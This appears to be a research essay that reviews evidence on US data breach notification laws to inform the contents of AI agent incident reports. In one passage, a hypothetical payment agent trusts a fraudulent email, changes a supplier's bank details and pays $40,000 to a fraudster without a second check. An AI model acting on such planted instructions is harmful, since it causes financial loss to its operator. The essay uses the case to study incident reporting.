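# What AI agent incident reports should contain, judged by the evidence on data breach notification

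## What breach notification laws are and why they bear on AI agents

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people, and sometimes officials, that someone has got hold of their personal data. California passed the first comprehensive one in 2002, and every US state now has its own. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human direction. If companies must report what goes wrong with such agents, the evidence from two decades of breach notification may help us decide what the reports should contain.

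After a data breach, the company knows what happened but the affected people do not. The company has reasons not to tell them, including the risk of scrutiny from regulators and a backlash from consumers (Kesari, 2023, *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*). A company whose AI agent has deleted a client's files is in much the same position.

Most researchers have compared places or periods with different rules on whether companies had to send a notice, who got it and how soon. Few have compared notices with different contents. The evidence is therefore stronger on who should receive an AI agent incident report than on what it should contain.

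### California's law and its spread

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002) out of concern about identity theft. The bill's opening findings cite the Los Angeles County sheriff's department, which received 1,932 identity theft cases in 2000, 108 percent more than the year before. They also cite the attorney general's view that victims must act quickly to limit the damage. The governor approved the bill on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

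The bill required any business in California that owned or licensed computerised personal data to disclose a breach to each resident whose unencrypted data an unauthorised person had acquired, or had probably acquired. Personal data meant a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number with the code needed to access it. A business that held the data for someone else had to tell the owner immediately. If notification would cost more than $250,000 or reach more than 500,000 people, the business could use email, its website and the major statewide media instead of individual letters. Injured customers could sue for damages. The bill did not specify what a notice must contain or require businesses to report breaches to a regulator.

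Simitian, a California legislator quoted in Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, wanted breach notification both to protect victims and to give the people responsible for databases an incentive to secure them better.

Forty-five states had such a law by the end of 2009, and Alabama, the last, adopted one in 2018. Because the laws spread slowly, researchers could study them for fifteen years by comparing states that had one with states that did not yet have one.

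### How the laws differ

Other states copied California's wording, adjusted it or wrote their own. The laws differ first in which kinds of data trigger the duty to notify. Dempsey's March 2026 comparison for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals (*IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*), places Hawaii's list among the narrowest, close to California's original one. California's list is now among the broadest because the state has added medical, biometric and genetic data and online passwords. Even the broadest lists leave out a person's search history. Most states also require that someone acquired the data, while in Florida and a few other states it is enough that someone accessed it.

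About 30 of the laws have a risk-of-harm exemption, which lets a company skip notification if it judges that the breach is unlikely to harm anyone. Because the company makes this judgment itself, the wording of the exemption matters. Arizona excuses a company that finds "substantial economic loss" unlikely. Vermont excuses a company only if it establishes that misuse is not reasonably possible, and New Hampshire requires notification if the company cannot reach a conclusion. New Jersey also requires companies to keep a written record of the decision for five years, and Alaska requires them to tell the attorney general when they intend to rely on the exemption. California, Illinois and Texas are among the states with no such exemption, although every state excuses the loss of encrypted data in some form.

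Every state requires companies to tell the people affected by a breach. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, counts 36 jurisdictions that also require a report to the attorney general or another state agency. (Dempsey counts 34 laws that name the attorney general.) Many require this report only when the number of affected residents is above a threshold, commonly 500 or 1,000. Only 21 jurisdictions publish the reports in an online portal. In addition, 42 jurisdictions exempt financial institutions that comply with federal rules, and the federal agencies that receive banks' reports do not publish them. By contrast, the European Union's data protection regulation requires companies to report to the regulator within 72 hours, and to tell individuals only if the risk to them is high.

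Deadlines have proved harder to get right than California's drafters expected. Their law required disclosure "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", and most states still use similar wording. Companies told consumers of some breaches months or even years late, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 446* (2025). The bill replaced the phrase with a limit of 30 days from discovery, with allowances for police work and for establishing the scope of the breach. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse estimates that only about 10 percent of Californian notifications from 2020 to 2025 would have met a 30-day limit. That estimate seems to count from the date of the breach rather than its discovery,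 so it probably understates how many would have met the new rule. Twenty jurisdictions now set deadlines of 30 to 60 days.

Individuals have an explicit right to sue over violations in 24 of the 51 jurisdictions. Attorneys general can enforce the law everywhere.

Which law applies depends on where the customer lives. A retailer in Oregon that loses Californians' data must notify them under California law, so a national company must follow dozens of laws. This also makes the laws harder to study, because a rule in one state can change what companies do in another.

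### Four routes from disclosure to less harm

Romanosky and colleagues expected notification to reduce identity theft by prompting consumers to take precautions and companies to invest in security. Verstraete and Zarsky (2021), in *Optimizing Breach Notification*, add that it also gives regulators and experts information. They also defend notification as a matter of respect for the people affected, whether or not it prevents any harm. It helps to separate four ways an AI agent incident report could reduce harm, because each depends on a different reader.

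The most familiar way a breach notice helps is by letting people protect themselves. A woman who learns that a thief has her Social Security number can freeze her credit report, which stops others from opening accounts in her name. She needs a prompt, plainly worded notice addressed to her that says which data leaked and what she can do. Knowing the technical cause helps her little. Verstraete and Zarsky doubt that such notices still achieve much. They argue that everyone should freeze their credit anyway, so each further notice adds less, and that a constant stream of notices may lead people to ignore them all. They make an exception for leaked passwords, because changing a password is quick and effective.

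The second route is to make companies fear the consequences of a breach. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, describe the hope that companies would spend more on security beforehand if customers could move to more careful companies and negligent ones would be sued. For this to work, customers, investors, journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers need to know the company's name, the scale of the damage and any evidence of carelessness. Speed matters less, because a later report can still damage the company's reputation.

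A company that expects disclosure to hurt it has a reason to avoid disclosing. Verstraete and Zarsky give the example of ransomware, an attack in which criminals lock a company out of its own files and demand payment. The lockout alone may not trigger a duty to notify, but a long loss of access might. A company that pays at once can keep the attack quiet, so a law meant to improve security may encourage ransom payments.

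Regulators and other intermediaries can also act for people who cannot do much alone. An attorney general can seek an injunction, compensation or a penalty, and a joint investigation by several states into a breach at Uber ended in a $148 million settlement. Credit agencies can watch for fraudulent accounts. In *Notification of Data Security Breaches*, Schwartz and Janger (2007) proposed a new body, a "coordinated response agent", that would scrutinise each company's decision whether to notify, start automatic protection for affected customers and regulate the wording of notices. To investigate, intermediaries need to know what happened, how many people it affected, what the company did before and afterwards, and whom to ask for more information.

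The last route is through other companies, which can fix the same weakness before it hurts them. Their engineers need a detailed technical account of the cause, but not the name of the company that reported it. Verstraete and Zarsky suggest that anonymous reports to a central repository might be enough, perhaps with some immunity for those who report, and near misses are worth collecting as well. Ordinary breach reports come too late to warn the next target of an attack in progress, so the main benefit is better standards over the years.

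The size of this benefit is disputed. The legal scholar Derek Bambauer has pointed out that attackers often use known weaknesses for which a fix already exists, in which case one more report adds little. Verstraete and Zarsky take the opposite view but call for more research. Bambauer's objection probably applies less to AI agents, whose ways of failing are newer and less well catalogued. The direct evidence is thin, since it comes from a handful of chief information security officers describing their own work. A clinic at UC Berkeley interviewed them for a study that TRUST's *CSO Perspective on Security Breach Notification Laws* (2007) describes, and an extract in Schneier's *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (2007) includes their view that news of breaches elsewhere helped them stay alert.

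A single document serves these readers badly, because a company that fears publicity has a reason to hide the cause of a breach from the engineers who could learn from it. Massachusetts has gone furthest in separating what the state is told from what the public is told. The state receives a detailed account of the circumstances, but the company is not allowed to tell residents how the breach occurred.

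### The terms of an AI agent report

An agent incident is an event in which an AI agent's actions caused harm, directly or indirectly. A near miss is an event in which they could have caused harm but did not. The developer is the organisation that built the model or agent, and the operator is the person or organisation that configured and ran it. One company may be both.

In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler buys an agent from a software company and lets it pay suppliers' invoices. One evening an email arrives with new bank details for a regular supplier. The agent updates the record and pays $40,000 to a fraudster, and nobody notices until the supplier complains three days later.

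The software company is the developer and the wholesaler is the operator. The email was the immediate trigger. The root cause, the underlying condition without which the incident would not have happened, was that the agent could change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account without a second check. Operator role means what the operator instructed, permitted, monitored and did before and during the incident. The wholesaler had given the agent permission to do both, had set no spending limit and had not read the payment log.

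Remediation is what the companies did to stop the harm, repair it and prevent a recurrence. The wholesaler, for example, might cut off the agent's access to the bank, pay the supplier and add an approval step. A verifiable commitment is a dated promise with a stated test that lets an outsider tell whether the company kept it. For example, a company could promise that from 1 March a named employee will approve every payment to a changed account, and that an auditor will submit ten false invoices in April and publish the results. "We will strengthen our controls" is not a verifiable commitment because it includes no date or test.

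California's 2002 law already dealt with a version of the split between developer and operator. Whoever held the data had to alert its owner, who had to alert the public. With AI agents, the developer and operator may each know only part of what happened. The wholesaler knows what it permitted the agent to do, but perhaps only the software company can explain why the agent trusted the email.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. Lawmakers could define a breach with a short list of data types, but no such list exists for the harm an agent can do. There is also no general equivalent of the credit freeze for agent incidents, so breach research on self-protection will carry over less easily than research on regulators or company behaviour.

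### Three grades of support

Breach research can support a proposed item in an AI agent report to three degrees. An item is *tested directly* if researchers have compared breach rules with and without it. For example, Kesari compared states that require a report to a regulator with states that do not, so sending reports to a regulator counts as tested directly. The label means only that a test exists, and the result may be weak or even unfavourable. The tests also concern personal data, so even a good result may not hold for AI agents.

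An item is *supported only through a route* if nobody has tested the item itself but researchers have found some evidence for a route that depends on it. For example, if reports to regulators reduce identity theft, that lends some support to including the root cause, since a regulator who does not know the cause can hardly judge whether the company has fixed it. But this inference could be wrong, because regulators may have received the reports without using that part of them.

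Everything else is *untested*, which is not evidence against it. For example, breach researchers never had reason to study whether a company should state the exact version of the model its agent ran on.

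## Identity theft before and after notification laws

Americans reported about 154,000 identity thefts to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2002 and about 266,000 in 2009, according to figures that Romanosky and colleagues obtained. Most states adopted breach notification laws over the same years. Complaints also rose in states that had no law, so something else was increasing them everywhere, and the national rise doesn't show that the laws made identity theft worse. To judge a law, researchers have to estimate how many complaints the state would have received without it.

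### Comparing a state that passed a law with one that did not

The usual method is difference-in-differences, which Kesari illustrates with two neighbouring states. Colorado adopted a notification law in 2006, while New Mexico had none until 2017. Colorado's identity theft reports fell from 92.5 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 89 in 2007. New Mexico's rose from 83 to 87.5. If Colorado's reports would also have risen by 4.5 without the law, they would have reached 97, so the estimated effect is a fall of 8:

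(89 − 92.5) − (87.5 − 83) = −3.5 − 4.5 = −8 reports per 100,000 people

More than half of that fall comes from the rise in New Mexico. If New Mexico's reports rose for a purely local reason, such as a new gang of thieves, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to Colorado's law. The method relies on the parallel trends assumption, which is that without the law, reports in the two states would have changed by the same amount, even if their levels differed. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the law, so they check whether reports in the two states moved together before it. Kesari gives Arizona and South Dakota as a pair for which the assumption is less plausible.

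With many states and many years, researchers make the same comparison with a regression:

log(complaints) = β × law + state effect + period effect + controls + error

Here "law" is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before. The state effect removes anything constant about a state, such as California's size, and the period effect removes anything that affects the whole country at once, such as a national news story about identity theft. β is then roughly the proportional change in complaints when a law takes effect.

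### The first estimate: a fall of about 6 percent

Romanosky and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure the laws' effect on identity theft. They got the FTC's monthly complaint counts through a freedom of information request and grouped them into half-years from 2002 to 2009. They controlled for income, unemployment, population, state credit freeze laws, and a federal law that gave everyone a free credit report each year. They also controlled for complaints about other kinds of fraud, as a stand-in for identity theft unrelated to companies, such as theft from a lost wallet.

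Romanosky and colleagues found, in a paper published in 2011, that notification laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. In a working version of the paper, the estimate was 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8 percent, so the effect could have been trivial or fairly large.

The result also depends somewhat on how identity theft is measured. When the team used complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of the total, the estimated fall was 4.1 percent and only marginally significant, meaning that if the laws had no effect, chance alone would produce an estimate at least that far from zero between 5 and 10 percent of the time. The team preferred the logarithmic model because it fitted the data better.

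They describe the result as a fall in identity theft caused by data breaches, but they measured complaints about identity theft of every kind. The surveys and case files they cite suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of the thefts that could be traced came from companies. On those figures, the laws would have had to prevent between 16 and 22 percent of the thefts that breaches caused to reduce the total by 5.7 percent. That would be a large effect for laws that work mainly by making companies send letters. Perhaps breaches cause more identity theft than victims realise, or perhaps the true effect is near the bottom of the interval.

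Nearly all of the fall was in the more urban states. In the less urban ones, the working version estimates a fall of 0.9 percent, with a standard error of 2.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The team also estimated the effect at different times after adoption, and the fall was statistically significant only at one year, when it was about 3 percent. They suggest that people took precautions for a while and then got used to the notices. I would be cautious about this explanation, since the estimates for six months (1.7 percent) and eighteen months (2.4 percent) are too close to the one-year figure to rule out chance.

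Strict laws did not reduce identity theft more than other laws did. The team classed a law as strict if it applied whenever someone had acquired the data, covered businesses, data brokers and government, and let individuals sue. Because they tested these features together, they could have missed a benefit from any one of them.

States may also have legislated because identity theft was unusually high, in which case complaints might have fallen anyway. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not adopt laws earlier or faster. Bills took effect between about ten weeks and two and a half years after filing, with no visible relation to the amount of theft. Simitian, the California legislator, attributed his state's law to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures" and several other accidents. These checks mostly compare levels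 of identity theft, so they could miss a state that legislated just as its complaints were peaking.

### A longer period and a less certain result

Vaaler and Greenwood mainly studied whether companies suffered fewer breaches, but they also analysed the FTC's annual identity theft figures for the 50 states and the District of Columbia. They found a fall of about 5 percent for 2005 to 2010, close to the earlier estimate. For 2005 to 2019 the fall was about 3 percent, with a standard error of 2.8 points, which they could not distinguish from zero. They concluded that the laws had done little in the longer term to reduce the misuse of data.

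Vaaler and Greenwood's numbers do not support so firm a conclusion. The 95 percent interval around the longer estimate runs from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 2 percent, which includes both figures that Romanosky and colleagues reported. Vaaler and Greenwood call their result a precisely estimated null because they treat any effect smaller than 36 percent of a standard deviation as too small to matter. But the standard deviation of complaints mostly reflects differences in population between states. In Romanosky and colleagues' half-yearly data it was 1.32 on the logarithmic scale, and 36 percent of that corresponds to a fall of about 38 percent. If the spread was similar in the annual data, a law that prevented a third of all identity theft would have counted as having no meaningful effect.

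Their year-by-year estimates also don't clearly show an effect that faded. In their model of the number of thefts, complaints were about 9 percent lower one year after a law, 22 percent lower after four years and 35 percent lower after more than ten years. The margin of error also grew, and from the sixth year the estimates were no longer statistically significant. In their other model, the falls were smaller, between 3 and 10 percent, and none was significant. Both sets of estimates are compatible with either a lasting fall that became harder to measure or no lasting fall.

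The effect of notification laws on identity theft became harder to measure because almost every state soon had one. By 2011, few states without a law remained, so the regression compared a state that adopted one that year largely with earlier adopters. In a breakdown that Vaaler and Greenwood published for the same states and years, comparisons with states that already had a law receive about 85 percent of the weight. If the early laws were still reducing theft year after year, a new law would appear ineffective by comparison. Vaaler and Greenwood repeated the analysis with a newer method that avoids such comparisons, and again found no persistent significant effect.

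Romanosky and colleagues date the first laws in Florida and Texas to 2005, Connecticut's to 2006 and Vermont's to 2007, but Vaaler and Greenwood list 2014 for Florida, 2009 for Texas and 2012 for the other two. The later dates seem to belong to statutes that replaced or amended earlier ones. If Vaaler and Greenwood used the later dates in their regressions, they counted Florida as having no law for nine years when it had one. Such errors tend to hide any effect the laws had.

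Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, studied breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017 with a different family of statistical models. They found that adopting a notification law slightly reduced the rate of identity theft, and that states with more breaches had more identity theft largely because they had more people. Together with the other two studies, this makes it fairly likely that identity theft fell by a few percent after the early laws, though it is unknown whether the fall lasted.

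### Estimating the effect of each provision

Someone designing a new reporting rule needs to know which parts of notification laws worked, so an average across all the laws is of limited use. Kesari tried to identify those parts with a method called synthetic control, which compares the state adopting a change with a weighted average of several other states. The weights are chosen so that the average matches the adopting state in the years before the change.

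Suppose a state had 80, 84 and 90 identity theft reports per 100,000 people in the three years before its law. No other state matches those numbers, but state A had 70, 74 and 80, and state B had 100, 104 and 110. Two thirds of A plus one third of B gives exactly 80, 84 and 90. In the year after the law, A has 84 reports and B has 114, so the same mixture gives 94. If the adopting state has 88, the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 6 reports per 100,000 people.

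In practice the match is never exact, and states adopted the same provision in different years. Kesari therefore used a version of the method that builds a mixture for each adopting state, using only states that had not yet adopted the provision, while also making the mixtures fit well on average. His data came from the FTC's annual reports for 2000 to 2020, and he accounted for internet access, age, race, education and credit card use. He left out states with fewer than five years of data before the change, which excluded California's original law.

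The table shows his average estimates.

| Provision | Change in reports per 100,000 people | Percentage change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any notification law | −4.50 | −5.55% |
| Report to a state regulator | −10.67 | −9.58% |
| Report to credit agencies | −10.43 | −7.71% |
| Fixed deadline for telling consumers | −7.88 | −9.32% |
| Notification when encrypted data is stolen with its key | −15.65 | −11.46% |
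| Right of individuals to sue | −3.66 | −3.40% |
| No risk-of-harm exemption | +5.15 | +4.91% |

The estimate for having any law is close to the one Romanosky and colleagues reached with a different method. Kesari infers from the other estimates that notifying bodies with more expertise and resources than the average consumer helps, though he says his analysis cannot show how. For example, a regulator might frighten companies into better security, or might be better at reaching victims.

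The encryption provision closes a loophole in the exemption for encrypted data. Many laws did not specify whether companies had to disclose a breach if the thief also took the key, and Kesari suspects that some companies used the loophole to avoid disclosing such breaches. California's legislators hoped that a tighter rule would encourage companies to use encryption, so the fall may be due more to better security than to extra notices.

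Surprisingly, as the last row shows, Kesari found more identity theft where companies cannot exempt themselves from notifying than where they can. He suggests that the exemption may reward good security. To claim it, a company generally has to investigate the breach, and a company that can do that properly may also protect its data better in other ways.

### How far to trust these estimates

Kesari gives no confidence intervals because, he explains, standard synthetic control does not produce them. He instead ran a placebo test, assigning the provision to random states at random dates 500 times and estimating the "effect" each time. The real estimate lay close to the tail of the resulting distribution, which is some evidence that the effect was more than noise. The test does not show whether the effect estimated at 9.58 percent is really larger than those estimated at 7.71 or even 3.40 percent,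 so the order of the provisions in the table means little.

The regulator estimate, a fall of 9.58 percent, depends on which states are included. When Kesari removed the states whose mixtures fitted badly, the fall shrank to 5.97 percent. When he removed states with extreme results, it was 8.42 percent. One of the most extreme results was Arizona's, a fall of more than 100 reports per 100,000 people, about nine times the average. Kesari says he excluded states that adopted a requirement after 2017 because there was too little data afterwards, but his table dates Arizona's to August 2018. Every check still showed a fall, and a range of 6 to 10 percent is a fairer summary than 9.58.

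The risk-of-harm result rests on very few states. Kesari lists eight jurisdictions without an exemption, but he excluded California, and the District of Columbia's rule took effect only in the last year of his data. That leaves Georgia, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Tennessee and Texas. By other counts, about 20 laws have no exemption, so he may have classified some of them differently. For each of the six states except Minnesota, the date he gives is also the date of the state's first notification law, so the estimate mixes the effect of having no exemption with the effect of introducing a notification law.

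This problem affects most of the table, because legislatures tend to pass provisions together. On 1 January 2007, Hawaii began to require reports to a regulator and to credit agencies, covered encrypted data and gave individuals a right to sue. Ten of the 19 jurisdictions that Kesari lists with a fixed deadline introduced it on the same day as the duty to report to a regulator. New York, Louisiana and Virginia introduced that duty along with their first notification law. Kesari estimated the effect of each provision separately and did not control for the others, so when identity theft fell after several provisions took effect together, the same fall was counted in the estimate for each one. It would therefore be a mistake to add the percentages together or to read any one of them as the effect of that provision alone.

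### Where Sullivan and Maniff disagree

Sullivan and Maniff (2016), in *Data Breach Notification Laws*, had already examined individual provisions, using data up to 2015. According to Kesari, they regressed identity theft rates on the provisions. They then sorted states into better, mixed and worse performers and looked at which provisions tended to occur together in each group.

Both studies found less identity theft where companies had to report to regulators and credit agencies, and where individuals could sue. Their results conflict on every other provision they both cover. Kesari found that risk-of-harm exemptions, encryption rules and deadlines for telling consumers were each associated with less identity theft, while the other study found that each was associated with more.

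Kesari attributes his disagreement with Sullivan and Maniff to his longer study period and different method. The period probably matters most for the findings on notification deadlines. By his dates, only four states had a deadline by the end of 2015, and 13 of the 19 jurisdictions adopted theirs in 2017 or later. Sullivan and Maniff therefore had few deadlines to study, while Kesari had many with only a few years of data after the change.

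Neither method is clearly better. Kesari's deals more carefully with states whose identity theft trends already differed before a provision took effect. But a regression that includes several provisions at once tries to separate the effects of provisions that states adopted together, which his does not. The findings on regulators and credit agencies deserve more confidence because the two methods agree. On exemptions and deadlines they give opposite results, so it would be unwise to rely on either.

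### Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft

Every study described so far relies mainly on voluntary complaints from victims. Many victims never complain, and some discover the theft only months or years after the breach that led to it. Kesari notes that the attorneys general and consumer agencies of 25 states contribute complaints directly to the FTC's database, which probably raises the number of complaints recorded in those states.

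Under-reporting has little effect on the results if it stays constant, because the methods compare changes. But a notification law may change how often people complain. Someone who receives a breach notice may check their credit report, find a loan they never took out and report it to the FTC. Without the notice, they might have found the loan much later or never known where to report it. Complaints would then rise even if theft did not, and the studies would understate any benefit of the law.

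Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by searching two newspapers in each state for the phrase "identity theft" as a measure of public awareness. Including this measure did not change their findings, but newspaper coverage is a poor guide to what people do after they receive a letter. In one of Vaaler and Greenwood's models, fraud complaints rose by about 19 percent after a law took effect, possibly because notices made people more willing to complain, but their other model showed no such rise.

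Extra complaints could also explain why Kesari found more reported theft in states without a risk-of-harm exemption, since companies there must send more notices. He rejects this explanation because complaints did not generally rise after states adopted their first laws. That is not a strong reason, because a law could prompt some complaints and still lower the total by preventing thefts.

The bias could also run the other way, because a notice that offers a helpline may lead victims to call the company instead of the FTC. Complaints would then fall even if theft did not. Nobody has measured how large either effect is. Asking a random sample of people whether they had been victims would avoid much of the problem, but Romanosky and colleagues needed figures for every state over many years and knew of no source other than the FTC.

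### Companies that follow one state's rule everywhere

All of these methods assume that a law in one state leaves the others unaffected. A national retailer that starts encrypting customer records because of a Texas rule will probably encrypt its Ohio customers' records too. Identity theft may then fall in both states, and a comparison between them would show no effect. The same happens when one attorney general's investigation leads a company to improve its security nationwide.

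This kind of spillover would usually make a law look less effective than it was, especially in states that adopted one late, after national companies had already adjusted. Romanosky and colleagues tested whether a new law had less effect once many other states had one, and found no significant sign that it did. They also point out that many breaches are local, because a school, a hospital or a state agency mostly holds data on people who live nearby. Some spillover is still likely, and it may partly explain why Vaaler and Greenwood found less of an effect over the longer period.

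It probably matters more for some provisions than others. A company can hardly encrypt its data for one state's residents only, but it can easily send a report to one state's regulator and not to another's. Any improvement the regulator then demands may still spread to other states.

### What this implies for the content of a report

All of the estimates above count a law that required only a warning the same as one that required an account of what had happened. They suggest that sending a report to a regulator probably helps, but they don't show what the report should contain.

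An earlier study, Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Reduce Medical Identity Theft?* (2022), comes closest to testing whether the content of a notice matters. Since 2016 California has required notices to follow a set format, with clear headings for what happened, how it happened and what people can do. Vaaler and Greenwood report that Kesari found a significant fall in medical identity theft in the state after the change. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a standard form, but it concerns one state and one type of theft, and California was also tightening its rules on encrypted data at about that time. The result also cannot show which heading helped, if any did.

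The regulator result only indirectly supports including the root cause. Alabama's law, which came too late to be included in Kesari's estimate, requires companies to give a synopsis of events, the approximate number of residents affected, any free services on offer and a contact for further information. If the earlier laws required no more than that, any reduction in identity theft they achieved did not depend on companies stating the root cause in the report. Perhaps the regulator's ability to ask further questions mattered more.

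The encryption rule suggests that a report that mentions a safeguard should also state whether it worked during the incident. A company that says its stolen data was encrypted is telling the truth, but it leaves out the important part if the thief also has the key. Similarly, the wholesaler whose agent paid a fraudster might truthfully report that it required a person to approve large payments. The reader also needs to know whether the agent could avoid that rule by splitting one large payment into several small ones. The support for this recommendation is indirect, since it depends on an analogy and on a result that Sullivan and Maniff did not find.

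The identity theft studies did not test the value of reporting operator role or verifiable commitments. A breach law could require a company to state who had access to the data, or to promise an improvement by a certain date, but none of these researchers compared states that required such statements with states that did not.

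## Whether companies improved their security

Identity theft could have fallen after notification laws because people protected themselves or companies protected their data better. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) describes the presumed motive for companies as the fear of losing customers. Companies seldom publish what they spend on security, so researchers have looked for visible signs of it, such as up-to-date software, encrypted records, new security executives and fewer breaches.

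### The age of web server software

A web server is the program that sends a company's web pages to visitors. Hackers regularly find flaws in these programs, and the makers release new versions that fix them. To install a new version, a company may have to take its website offline for a while or rewrite pages that no longer work, so a company that runs an old version has probably put off some of this work.

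*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) measured companies' security effort by the age of their web server software. A web server usually sends its software's name and version number along with each page, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that saves copies of websites, keeps both. Murciano-Goroff collected these records for 213,810 American companies from 2000 to 2018 and calculated how many months had passed since the release of the version each company was running.

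Companies with older software suffered more hacks. Of about 172,600 companies that used Apache, the most common web server of the period, 423 suffered a hack that became public between 2005 and 2018. Allowing for size, industry, year and web traffic, a company whose software was twice as old had about 12.5 percent higher odds of a hack in a given year. The paper reports an increase of 18.5 percent for each extra month, but its model uses the logarithm of age, so that figure is the increase when the age is multiplied by about 2.7. Old software may not have caused the hacks, because a company that neglects its web server may neglect other things too.

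To test California's law, Murciano-Goroff used difference-in-differences to compare companies based in California with companies based elsewhere. The law also covered companies elsewhere with Californian customers, so he kept only businesses whose customers live nearby, such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, and excluded states bordering California. These restrictions handle spillover between states better than the identity theft studies could, but they also mean that the main result comes from 14,000 to 15,000 Apache websites, a small fraction of the 213,810.

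The law made these companies' software 0.33 months (about ten days) newer, a 1.7 percent reduction from the average age of 19 months. The version number was hidden in about a tenth of the records. If those companies were all running the newest version, the reduction was 2.7 percent, and if they were running software of average age, it was 1.9 percent. The paper's abstract gives 1.8 to 2.8 percent, which differs slightly from its tables.

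Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest, and the figures on hacking suggest it is even smaller than that implies. Even if old software caused all the extra hacks, software that was 1.7 to 2.7 percent newer would reduce the odds of a hack by less than half a percent.

The estimate is also less certain than it looks, because only California adopted a law in these years, so anything else that happened to Californian companies at the time would count as an effect of the law. In July 2002, the announcement of a serious flaw in Apache led many companies to update at once. Murciano-Goroff says he used only the period after this rush, which leaves at most a year of data from before the law took effect in July 2003.

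He concludes that larger companies responded more, which would make sense if they had more to lose, but his numbers are hard to reconcile. By his estimates, the software of companies with more than 250 employees became 1.3 to 1.6 months newer. In the same analysis, smaller companies' software became about half a month newer. Both figures exceed the 0.33 months he found for all companies together, though an average should normally lie between the figures for the two groups.

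He found no detectable change among companies that used Microsoft's web server. This is weak evidence about their effort, because Microsoft's records show only major versions, which leaves out most security fixes.

Web server software is also only a small part of security. If a florist's website held no customer data, the law gave the florist little reason to update its server software. A company that took the law seriously might have encrypted its customer database without updating its web server software.

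### Hospitals and the encryption exemption

*Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data* (Miller and Tucker, 2011) studied hospitals in states with and without notification laws. According to Murciano-Goroff, it found that hospitals encrypted more of their data where a law excused them from notifying anyone about the loss of encrypted records.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The exemption for encrypted data gave hospitals a specific reason to encrypt their records, because those that did would not have to write to thousands of patients when a laptop went missing. A hospital with only a general fear of bad publicity would have no particular reason to choose encryption, and might train its staff, hire a consultant or do nothing.

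Encryption does not necessarily reduce the number of breaches. Murciano-Goroff distinguishes it from software updates, which help keep intruders out, because encryption limits the damage once they have the data. It also does little against a thief who logs in with a nurse's password, because the system decrypts the records for anyone who logs in that way. A hospital could encrypt everything and still lose laptops as often as before, while its patients suffered less harm and received fewer notification letters.

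It is less clear whether hospitals followed only the letter of the exemption. Legislators wanted companies to encrypt, so a hospital that encrypted its records also served the law's purpose. It would have followed only the letter if it then kept the key where a thief could find it. Kesari found that identity theft fell after states closed this loophole, which is consistent with some companies having stored their keys this way. But nobody has checked how companies stored their keys before and after the change.

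### Two studies of breach counts that disagree

If companies improved their security in ways that worked, they should have suffered fewer breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood tested this with the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database, which lists more than 9,000 breaches. They counted the breaches in each state and the District of Columbia for each year from 2005 to 2019, which gave 765 totals, and used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of notification laws on those totals.

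They found no significant fall. The table shows some of their results, converted into percentages from their coefficients and standard errors.

| Law or type of breach | Change in reported breaches | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any notification law | −4% | −24% to +21% |
| Any law, outside attacks only | 0% | −26% to +35% |
| Any law, internal causes only | +11% | −18% to +49% |
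| Law requiring a report to the attorney general | +2% | −25% to +39% |
| Law letting individuals sue | +12% | −42% to +119% |

They also found no significant fall when they left out the 500 largest listed companies, looked only at 2005 to 2010, or accounted for other state laws on data security and disposal.

Vaaler and Greenwood conclude that the laws were ineffective and again describe their results as precisely estimated nulls, but the intervals are too wide to support that. Their main result is compatible with a law preventing a fifth of all breaches, which would be a success. The interval for the number of records lost is even wider, running from a fall of about 70 percent to more than a fourfold increase. The threshold they used for identity theft is even more lenient here, since a fall of 80 percent in records lost would have counted as negligible. For the number of breaches, they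 compare a proportional change with a threshold in different units, 6.75 breaches a year.

A more basic problem is that researchers can count only the breaches that become public, and notification laws exist to make breaches public. The number they observe is

reported breaches = actual breaches × share that become public

Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and 20 of them become public. A new law pushes the companies to improve their security, so they suffer only 80, but the law also makes them disclose half of those. The number of reported breaches rises from 20 to 40. A researcher who relied on that number would conclude that the law had doubled breaches, when it had reduced them by a fifth.

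This seems to have happened to some extent. Vaaler and Greenwood describe a working paper by Nieuwesteeg (2017), who used the same database and found that the laws increased notifications, although companies still notified very rarely. The database also became more complete as states began to publish the reports they received. California, for example, began in 2012.

Vaaler and Greenwood tried to correct for this problem. They allowed for changes that affected every state in a given year, and they repeated the analysis without the breaches whose records seemed to come from attorneys general. The results did not change. But leaving out those breaches removes only part of the distortion, because notification letters can also make a breach public. A company that sends 50,000 letters can expect some of them to reach a journalist.

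Their data have two further weaknesses. The database starts in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and the same year that eleven other states' laws did, so it has little or nothing from before the first laws. It also tends to assign a breach to the company's home state, even if the customers live elsewhere. Both weaknesses make a real effect harder to find, and so would the doubtful adoption dates in their list of laws, if they are wrong.

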